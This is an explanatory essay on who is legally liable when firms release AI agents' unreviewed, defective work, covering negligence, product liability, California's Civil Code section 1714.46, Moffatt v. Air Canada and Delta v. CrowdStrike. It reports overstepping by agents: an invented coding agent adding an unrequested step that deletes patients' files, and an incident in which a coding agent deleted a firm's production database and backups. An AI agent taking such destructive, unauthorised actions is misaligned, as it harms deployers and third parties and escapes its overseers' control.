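# Who bears the duty of care when AI agents' defective work is released without review

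## What is a duty of care, and who might owe one for an agent's work?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and surgeons owe one to their patients. Anyone who causes harm by breaching such a duty is liable in negligence, and the injured person can sue for compensation. Judges developed these rules for human conduct and now have to adapt them to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing, testing and releasing code, with little human input. Agents produce code, reports and legal filings faster than people can check them. Firms release some of that work unread, and some of what they release is defective.

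### How an agent's work reaches the public

Someone first gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or drafting a report. The agent then produces output, often after dozens of steps in which it reads files, writes new ones, runs tests and corrects what failed. A person may review the result closely, glance at it or skip the review, which is the only stage a firm can omit and still have something to release. The firm then releases the work, as when a consultant sends a report to a client or a lawyer files a brief with a court. In software, the decisive step is usually the merge, which adds a change to the product's main body of code.

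In an invented case, a small company sells scheduling software to clinics, which give their patients a free companion app. One of the company's programmers asks a coding agent to change the medication-reminder function so that each clinic can set its own reminder times. The agent rewrites the function, the existing automated tests pass, and the programmer merges the change without reading it. The change causes three losses. One patient gets two reminders for a single dose, takes the drug twice and is injured. A clinic's appointment calendar, which shares code with the reminders, stops working for two days, and the clinic loses revenue. A clean-up step in the new code also erases personal files, including family photographs, from another patient's phone.

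A similar incident occurred in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database and the backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. The agent acted directly on a live system, whereas the programmer in the clinic case had a finished change to read and time to read it.

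Both stories involve the same cast.

| Party | In the clinic case | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying AI model | The company that trained the agent's model | Anthropic |
| Toolmaker: sells a coding agent or other application built on a model | The agent's vendor | The company that sells Cursor |
| Deployer: puts the agent's work into use or delivers it to others | The scheduling company | PocketOS |
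| Employee: sets the task, and reviews the result or does not | The programmer who merged the change | Whoever set the agent its task |
| Customer: buys from the deployer | The clinic | Car rental businesses |
| Outsider: has no contract with the deployer but can suffer from a defect | The two patients | People who rent the cars |

One company can hold two of these places, because some model developers also sell coding agents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divides the chain differently and counts data providers and hosting suppliers as separate parties (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). Railway would be a hosting supplier. The Institute also has a single category of "users", which is too broad for unreviewed work because the firm that releases the code and the employee who skipped the review may not have the same liability.

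### What guidance exists

Courts have decided very little about this. In England, "few cases have yet reached the courts" on AI harm of any kind, according to *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court. Americans have sued more often, but mostly over chatbots. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker* counted 13 product liability suits, several of them over suicides, and six defamation suits against AI companies by November 2025. The law firm Jones Walker reports that early rulings have let the product liability claims through the pleading stage, where a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true.

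Two Californian suits from the autumn of 2026 concern agents. In September a public interest nonprofit sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit claims that the company failed to rein in hundreds of its agents in the attack. In November four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar intrusions. Their pleading, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a business-practices statute rather than negligence. Both suits are about agents that got into outsiders' systems, not about a firm that shipped an agent's bad work to its own customers.

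Because there are so few judgments, lawyers rely on two other documents. The first comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. On 7 July 2026 it published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Matthew Lavy KC led the six drafters, who consulted eight experts. The statement covers unintended harm, but not intellectual property, data protection or the use of AI by public authorities. Its main conclusion is that existing English law can deal with harm caused by AI.

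The statement does not bind any court, and its drafters say it is not legal advice, as Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. It may still influence courts. English judges cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

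The American counterpart is unfinished. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, best known for its Restatements, which set out the rules from decided cases. In October 2024 its Council approved a different kind of project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Two law professors, Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, lead it as "reporters". Their advisers include judges, scholars and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

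Geistfeld said in the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the project took the form of Principles because there was too little case law to restate. It aims to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", as Geistfeld told the host of Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). The American Law Institute scheduled a meeting on a preliminary draft for 30 October 2026. Courts will not have to follow the finished text either. The project is also narrower than the English statement, since it concentrates on bodily injury and property damage. It covers the injured patient but not the clinic's lost revenue, and it covers the erased photographs only if data count as property.

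### What a claimant in negligence must prove

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the English statement, a claimant in negligence must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, a loss that the breach caused, and sufficient foreseeability of that loss. American courts use much the same list, though they divide it up in different ways.

A duty of care is always owed to somebody, so the injured patient must first show that the scheduling company owed one to people in the patient's position, namely those who follow the app's schedule for taking their medicine. English judges are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class, as A&O Shearman note. It is much easier to establish a duty to a group that the company can identify from its own product than to everyone a piece of software might someday affect.

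Breach means the defendant fell short of the standard of care, the level of care a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. A bad outcome does not prove breach, because careful people also release software with bugs. The patient would have to persuade the court that a reasonable company would not have merged this particular change to this function without reading it.

Causation is the link between the breach and the harm. Courts usually apply the "but for" test, asking whether the loss would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken proper care. In the clinic case the breach is a missing review, so the court has to decide whether a reviewer would have caught the double reminder. If a competent programmer would probably have missed it, the claim fails on causation, however careless the merge was.

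The last element is recoverable loss. The harm must be of a kind that is foreseeable and that negligence law compensates. Bodily injury qualifies easily. The clinic's lost revenue is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts compensate such loss in negligence only within limits.

### How contract and product liability differ

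Liability in contract comes from a promise. The clinic can rely on what the company promised in the subscription agreement, subject to anything the agreement excludes or caps, without showing that the company owed it a duty of care in negligence. The taskforce expects contract to be the main way in which businesses along an AI supply chain divide liability among themselves, through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and limitation clauses. The two patients have no contract with the scheduling company, so they will usually have to rely on negligence or product liability.

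Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Jurisdictions differ on whether software counts as a product. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only where it forms part of a physical product, according to A&O Shearman, although the Law Commission, the official law reform body, is to review that limit. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that, outside the Act and where nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states must write it into national law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). An English patient harmed by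 the same double reminder could therefore have to prove that the company was careless, while a patient in a member state that has adopted the directive would have to prove only that the software was defective and caused the harm.

Scholars disagree about how many of these harms negligence law should cover. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single regime suits every AI harm, and would assign different settings to negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation. The institute's second reporter, Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for governing AI models, but wants courts to extend it. One proposal would widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help the victim of a model that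 commits something like fraud, but probably not the clinic, which lost revenue because of a bug.

### Who along the chain might owe a duty

The agent is not a legal person and cannot owe a duty of care, so any duty must fall on the people and companies around it. The scheduling company is the most obvious candidate. The taskforce thinks that using AI as a tool may make little difference to whether a duty exists. Its example is a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care with or without software to help read the scan. By the same reasoning, if a company would owe patients a duty for reminder code written by its staff, it owes them one for reminder code written by an agent. The company's product also has a narrow and obvious use, which makes harm to patients easy to foresee. The programmer may owe a duty too, and so may the clinic, which has its own responsibilities to its patients and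 could be both claimant and defendant.

It is less clear whether the toolmaker owes a duty. In the radiology example, the developer of the scan-reading software may owe the patient one if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A coding agent only partly fits this description. Its vendor surely knows that some of the code will be wrong, but customers use the agent for products as different as medication reminders and video games, and their own programmers can read the code before releasing it. The taskforce adds that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already released updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman see a possible perverse incentive there, since a vendor might avoid the duty by fixing nothing. But they expect vendors to worry more that an unfixed fault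 makes injury more likely and would look like a breach if a court found a duty anyway.

Model developers are further from the harm, and the taskforce thinks they are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. This is because such a model has so many uses that a claimant may not be able to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

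The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that a developer's exposure grows as its system needs less human input. Yet the taskforce also accepts, as A&O Shearman report, that the more autonomous a system is, the harder judges may find it to hold its provider liable, unless tort law develops. That uncertainty does little to help the scheduling company, because its own programmer merged the change without reading it. The toolmaker's position depends heavily on whether a court would hold the developer, the deployer or both liable, which the taskforce's "and/or" leaves open.

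## Can a firm escape liability by saying the agent did it?

In the clinic case, the scheduling company's agent wrote the code that sends two reminders for one dose. It also added, without being asked by staff, a clean-up step that erases photographs. In court, the company might argue that the patient should blame the agent instead. Or it might admit some carelessness but argue that the agent's independent conduct was the real cause of the harm.

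### Why nobody can sue the agent

Courts can hold only legal persons liable, meaning humans and bodies such as companies that the law allows to own property and to sue and be sued. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate a victim. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute asking California's governor to approve a bill on the subject, points out that AI also has no liability insurance or bank account. If a firm could pass the blame to its agent, an injured patient would collect nothing and the firm would have less reason to be careful. The Institute compares a firm that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

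### What California's statute bars

The argument that the agent's independent conduct caused the harm has a stronger legal basis. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because a separate force broke the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury. Someone who leaves a building site unlocked, for instance, may argue that an arsonist caused the fire. A firm could try to argue that its agent was a separate cause in the same way.

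Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a firm from defending itself by saying the agent did it. The section has three clauses and took effect on 1 January 2026, after the Senate passed it 38–0 and the Assembly 78–0, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy.

A coding agent easily meets the definition of artificial intelligence in clause (a), which covers machine-based systems that vary in their autonomy and can infer from their input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments".

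Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the clinic case, this covers the model developer, the toolmaker and the scheduling company, and probably the programmer.

Clause (c) preserves a defendant's other arguments. It mentions evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Legislators added this clause late. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to those three subjects. The amendment gave them almost exactly the wording they wanted.

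If the injured patient sues the scheduling company in California, the company can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent rewrote the function that way on its own. But the patient still has to prove every element of negligence, and the company can argue that a competent reviewer would have missed the bug, that the toolmaker sold a faulty agent, or that the patient should have noticed taking the same drug twice.

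The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last official analysis of the bill, describes a similar case. A company skips recommended safety protocols for its navigation software, and a car running the software hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving flaws in the design or testing, whatever the software "decided" at the time. Merging an agent's work without review would be equivalent to skipping the protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) points out that the bill does not impose strict liability, which TechNet also feared, because it does not change the basis of liability. A company that took reasonable care still wins a negligence suit.

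A defendant who may not plead that the agent acted autonomously may still be able to plead that the harm was unforeseeable, since often nobody has predicted what an autonomous agent will do. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to foreclose that argument, yet clause (c) expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Judges will have to decide how much of the autonomy defence survives as an argument about foreseeability. The scheduling company could argue that nobody expects a change to reminder times to delete family photographs, but that argument is weak because its programmer could have read the deletion code in the change. A firm in PocketOS's position, with no finished change to inspect, could make a stronger argument, though a firm that gives an agent the power to delete a live database can hardly call the deletion unforeseeable.

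England has no such statute. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce reaches a similar result by comparing autonomous AI to a child. A child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. But the taskforce accepts that a developer cannot foresee all of its model's output.

Even if a firm cannot plead that the agent did it, jurors can still blame the agent. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in short stories about harm involving generative AI, including one about lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person using it and the system itself, and 36% of them blamed the system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.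 Participants who had blamed the system moved some of that blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. That range is very wide, and the participants answered an online survey rather than deliberating after a trial. Still, a toolmaker's lawyer in the clinic case would have a reason to emphasise the agent's strange behaviour even without a formal defence based on it, since jurors might shift some of the blame to the scheduling company or the patient.

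### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known attempt to use this excuse is in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused.

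Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Taken literally, the argument would also have covered information from its human staff. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's paraphrase, although news reports, and later the Senate committee in California, attributed them to the airline.

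Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

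The decision binds no court in the United States or England, and its reasoning on breach is thin. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have involved. The chatbot's wrong answer seems to have been almost enough by itself to establish breach. A patient suing over the double reminder would probably have to show more than the error itself.

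The claim in Moffatt also rested on something the airline had told a customer directly, which is a narrower wrong than releasing bad work. A&O Shearman report that English courts would probably treat a chatbot's statement as the firm's own if the firm presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority, but less readily if the firm clearly labelled the output as AI-generated and disclaimed any review of it. Liability also depends on the type of claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a small business whose customer-service model malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer accepts, and concludes that neither contract law nor agency law seems to hold the business liable. The claim in Moffatt succeeded in negligent misrepresentation, where the issue was whether the airline had taken care over what it told its customers.

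### Liability without personal fault

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce says that under English law the scheduling company cannot be vicariously liable for its agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability makes one party answer for a liability that another legal person has incurred, and an AI system cannot incur liability.

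An employer is liable for an employee's careless use of AI. If merging the reminder change unread was negligent, the company is liable for the programmer's negligence, even if its managers had written a sensible review policy and the programmer ignored it. The taskforce's position therefore does little to weaken a claim when a firm releases work without review, because a human usually chose to release it. It weakens a claim more when the programmer read the change closely but a subtle bug still hurt the patient. A firm might also let its agents merge their own work, so that no employee skipped a review. The claimant would then have to argue that the firm was negligent to set things up that way.

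Some English defendants owe a non-delegable duty, which they keep even when they properly give the task to someone else, so they can be liable when nobody on their side was careless. The taskforce covered these duties only in its final version, as Mills & Reeve note. Its examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Suppose an NHS trust, a public body that runs English hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The taskforce's reason, according to Mandagere, is that diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

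This duty depends on the relationship with the patient, regardless of the technology used. A court would probably not impose it on the scheduling company, which has not undertaken to treat anyone. The clinic might owe the duty if the reminders form part of its treatment. In that case, the clinic could be liable without fault even though it never saw the code, while the company that merged the code unread would be liable only if doing so was negligent.

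### Should the law treat agents like employees?

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, develops an analogy with *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. As Ramakrishnan describes this approach, an AI system's users and developers would be liable for conduct by the system that would be negligent or otherwise wrongful if the system were a legal person. The scheduling company would have to pay for the double reminder if a human programmer would have been negligent in writing the change, even if the company had reviewed it carefully.

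Holding a firm liable for its agents' mistakes is appealing largely because it treats people and machines alike. A firm with ten programmers pays for their careless mistakes even when its management is faultless. If the firm replaces them with agents and is liable only when some human was careless, the same mistakes cost the firm less and the people it injures bear the difference. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin similarly worry that legal rules that depend on intention might leave harmful conduct without a remedy, because AI agents do not have intentions as humans do.

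Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on American agency law, which makes a principal liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later approves (ratifies). A comparable rule could cover those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Merging an agent's code looks much like ratification, although it is debatable whether anyone can ratify code they have not read.

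Lawyers disagree about whether the existing doctrine of employer liability could cover AI agents. An employer's liability traditionally depends on control over how the work is done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer with the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) disagrees, because an agent's actions may be autonomous and unforeseeable, and because something that is not a person cannot be an employee. A legislature could change the rule about personhood.

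Ramakrishnan's objections would still apply after such a change, but they mostly concern the developers of general-purpose models, and some are weaker when the defendant is a deployer. One objection is that employers are not liable for employees who go off on a course of their own. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, ordinary vicarious liability would not cover the fraud. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wondered whether owners of "rogue" AI would claim that it had acted outside its duties. Most defective code is different because, like the clean-up step, it is a bad way of doing the assigned job, and employers are liable for jobs done badly.

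Ramakrishnan also argues that the employee analogy focuses on the wrong conduct. Suppose a model identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability even though it caused the problem. The same could happen in the clinic case if the agent correctly followed a mistaken specification from the scheduling company.

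Courts could address this by also applying ordinary negligence, but Ramakrishnan thinks the combination would distort incentives. Because the extra liability depends on the model's behavior, a developer would have some reason to train its model to refuse suspicious requests instead of verifying users' identities, even where verification prevented more harm. That distortion looks small for a deployer, because a reviewer who catches the double reminder prevents both the injury and the liability.

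"Negligence" by a machine is much harder to define. A model can sometimes plausibly be described as weighing a risk badly, but often it just produces an answer, with no intelligible deliberation for a court to judge. Some scholars would instead compare error rates and call a system negligent if it does worse than competent humans at the same task. Ramakrishnan replies that this test becomes circular once the humans rely on the system. If nearly all competent doctors use one diagnostic model, its error rate is also theirs, so it can never fall below their standard. Some tasks have no sensible human comparison, as when a general-purpose assistant that runs a house malfunctions and burns it down.

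Courts can still judge an agent's code by the standard of a competent human programmer. An expert could testify whether such a programmer would have written a reminder function that fires twice for one dose, and the court would not need a theory of how the agent reasoned. But that standard will weaken as agents write more of the code and fewer programmers work without them. A legislature could avoid the problem by making deployers pay for every harmful defect, though that would go well beyond treating agents as employees, since employers do not pay for their employees' blameless mistakes.

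Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage. When an agent defrauds someone, the limits on recovery for pure economic loss often prevent the victim from recovering anything in negligence. Attributing the fraud to the developer would allow the victim to recover, and Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in ascribing intentions to a system that pursues goals. Ramakrishnan still prefers a wider duty of care, partly because a careless testing firm or data supplier may have contributed to the fraud, and neither is plausibly the agent's employer. The employee analogy also would not help the clinic recover its lost revenue, because the company would be liable only for what a careless human programmer would have owed.

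## Who can sue over the defect, and for which losses?

Courts compensate some kinds of loss far more readily than others. A company sued for negligence can ask the judge to dismiss the claim because no duty of care covers that kind of loss, and judges often rule on this before hearing any evidence about how carefully the company worked. If the judge agrees, the programmer in the clinic case never has to explain why nobody read the change before its release. That merge injured a patient, cost a clinic two days' revenue and erased another patient's photographs, and courts would treat the three claims very differently.

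### The injured patient

The patient who took the drug twice has the strongest claim. A firm whose conduct creates a risk of bodily injury ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people it could foresee injuring, with or without a contract. The claim also covers money losses that follow from the injury. If the patient is a self-employed carpenter who misses two weeks of work, the scheduling company, if liable, must pay the lost earnings. The clinic's lost income, however, is pure economic loss, which a claimant usually can't recover in negligence.

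### The clinic's lost revenue

The economic loss rule generally prevents a claimant from recovering pure economic loss in negligence. It applies both between parties to a contract, such as the clinic and the scheduling company, and between strangers, but for different reasons.

Between contracting parties, the usual reason is that they have already had the chance to divide the risk. The leading American case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines. The defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the charterers wanted repair costs and the income they lost while the ships were out of service. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself. Buyers can bargain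 for a warranty, pay less for a weaker one, or insure. If they could also sue in negligence for such losses, the court feared, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". *East River* was a maritime case, but most states have adopted similar rules.

The California Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a service in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). Kwang Sheen asked the bank to change the terms of some home loans and later lost the house to foreclosure. Sheen argued that the bank owed a duty to process, review and respond to the application carefully. The court held that the bank owed no such duty in negligence, because the claim was for purely financial loss and was not independent of the loan contract. The clinic's claim has the same weakness, since the clinic is complaining that scheduling software it paid for stopped working. A Californian judge would probably limit the clinic to its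 remedies under the subscription agreement, without deciding whether anyone should have read the code.

Strangers have no contract to sue under. Courts limit their claims mainly because financial losses spread so far. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamer's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the people who had chartered the ship and could not use it. Four years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, a lender had relied on an accounting firm's careless audit of a borrower. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In the clinic case, a visiting specialist might also lose two days of fees because of the outage, and the café next door might lose some customers. Each loss is foreseeable in a general way, but a company that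 had to pay for all such losses could not estimate its liability before releasing anything.

The line between property damage and purely financial loss can look arbitrary. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the four further batches it could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property, even though the same carelessness caused it.

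California allows some plaintiffs to recover from a defendant they had no contract with. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a building contractor whose delay kept the restaurant closed, although the airport's owner had hired the contractor. The work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant. In 2019 the same court refused to extend this to businesses that lost trade because of a large gas leak nearby. A clinic that tried to sue the toolmaker for its lost revenue would look more like those businesses, since the toolmaker sold a general coding agent and had probably never heard of the clinic. The economic loss rule therefore sends the clinic back to its contract and also tends to protect everyone further up the chain.

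### Advice and professional services

A client can usually sue a lawyer or an accountant in negligence for purely financial loss, even though they have a contract. The American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm makes professional services an exception to the rule against such suits, partly because clients hire professionals for their judgment and can seldom spell out in a contract what good judgment requires. Most American courts have declined to extend this exception to programmers.

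Another exception covers negligent misstatement. Someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable for the financial losses of people who reasonably relied on it, if they belonged to the limited group it was meant to guide. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers, who overstated the weight and gave the buyer a copy of their certificate. The buyer could recover the overpayment because the certificate's whole purpose was to guide the buyer. The same exception allowed Jake Moffatt to recover a purely financial loss from Air Canada.

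The English counterpart starts with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy, was told that it was, and lost money when the customer failed. The House of Lords, then the highest court, said that a person who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost its claim, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994) the Lords extended the principle to services and allowed a claimant who had a contract with the defendant to sue in negligence as well.

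English courts do not assume that every supplier accepts this wider responsibility. In *Robinson v P E Jones* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a builder who sold a house with defective flues had promised only what the contract stated, and contrasted builders with professionals who give advice or prepare reports. A software company that sells a finished calendar looks more like the builder, while a consultancy that advises a client in a report on which markets to enter looks more like one of those professionals. If AI agents produced both the calendar and the report and nobody reviewed them, the consultancy's client could probably sue in negligence for its financial loss, while the clinic could not.

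### The erased photographs

The second patient's claim depends on whether erasing a file counts as property damage. If it does, the loss is not purely economic and the ordinary duty of care can apply. Otherwise, the patient's loss is purely economic, like the clinic's, but the patient is not a party to the clinic's contract.

American decisions differ on whether lost data counts as property damage. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court treated a pharmacy's loss of stored computer data as a commercial loss and barred its negligence claim against the system's supplier. Courts have disagreed more openly in insurance cases. A federal judge in Arizona held in 2000 that a computer distributor suffered "physical damage" when a power cut wiped its custom settings, but another federal appeals court held in 2003 that software and data are not tangible property.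 Those two rulings interpreted policy wording, so they are only indirect guides to negligence.

New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that conversion, the wrong of taking or destroying someone's property, can apply to electronic records. But conversion requires a deliberate act of control over the property, and the scheduling company shipped code that nobody had read and did not know that the clean-up step existed. The owner of the deleted files therefore has a weaker claim for conversion than if the company had deleted them on purpose.

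English law is also unsettled. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a database manager could not keep a client's database as security for unpaid fees, because an electronic database cannot be physically possessed. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a thing may be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories, but it does not settle whether careless deletion counts as damage. Consumers may be able to claim more simply under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which gives them a repair or compensation when digital content supplied under a contract damages their device or their other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented it. The patient would need a contract with the company, perhaps formed by accepting the app's terms. The European Union's new product liability rules cover some lost data directly.

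Even a patient who proves damage to property may recover little, because family photographs have almost no market value and American courts generally do not compensate sentimental value. For most people the main loss would be the distress, but the courts are also cautious about compensating distress without physical injury. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey decision that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who suffered distress after eating its meat-filled food.

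### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best current test of liability for releasing an unchecked defect comes from an update that CrowdStrike sent customers on 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. The update was for Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. It crashed more than eight million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

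Delta Air Lines (2024) gave its account of the failure in a complaint it filed in a Georgia state court that October. Microsoft had certified a version of Falcon's kernel software that defined 20 data fields, and the update introduced a twenty-first. Falcon then tried to read memory it had no permission to read, and Windows shut down. Many computers crashed again at each restart, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

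Delta alleges that CrowdStrike did not test the update on even one computer, and that such a test would have crashed the machine. It says CrowdStrike sent the update to all customers at once, although a staged release, starting with perhaps 1% of machines, would have revealed the fault early. It also says CrowdStrike had no way to reverse the update, and that Delta received it despite having left automatic updates off so that its own staff could control changes. The complaint quotes CrowdStrike's later analysis, which accepted that such updates should go out in stages.

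CrowdStrike replies that Delta made its own outage worse by relying on old computer systems and refusing help. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that American and United were almost back to normal within three days. CrowdStrike also asked a federal court to declare that it had not been grossly negligent, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In the Georgia case, NBC Philadelphia reported, it asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the economic loss rule stopped Delta from turning a contract claim into a negligence claim.

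On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the suit continue. Stempel's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) lists three surviving claims: gross negligence, computer trespass, and part of a fraud claim, which concerns CrowdStrike's promise to keep any "unauthorized back door" out of the airline's systems. For gross negligence, Ellerbe relied on the allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025) notes that she applied the "indulgent standards" of a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the allegations were true. Under the ruling, skipping such a basic test can be gross negligence if Delta proves it.

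The decision was less of a defeat for Delta than Transportation Today suggests. Ellerbe dismissed fraud claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract on 30 June 2022, but Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and unfair business practices claims, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025).

Delta did worse on the economic loss rule. Ellerbe found its general arguments for escaping the rule unpersuasive and wrote that one of them "would eviscerate" it. Both companies were "sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule but did not. A claim can escape the rule if it rests on a duty independent of the contract. Georgia's computer trespass statute creates such a duty by forbidding anyone to knowingly interfere with another's computer without authority. The gross negligence claim is more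 vulnerable to the rule because CrowdStrike was updating Delta's computers only under the contract.

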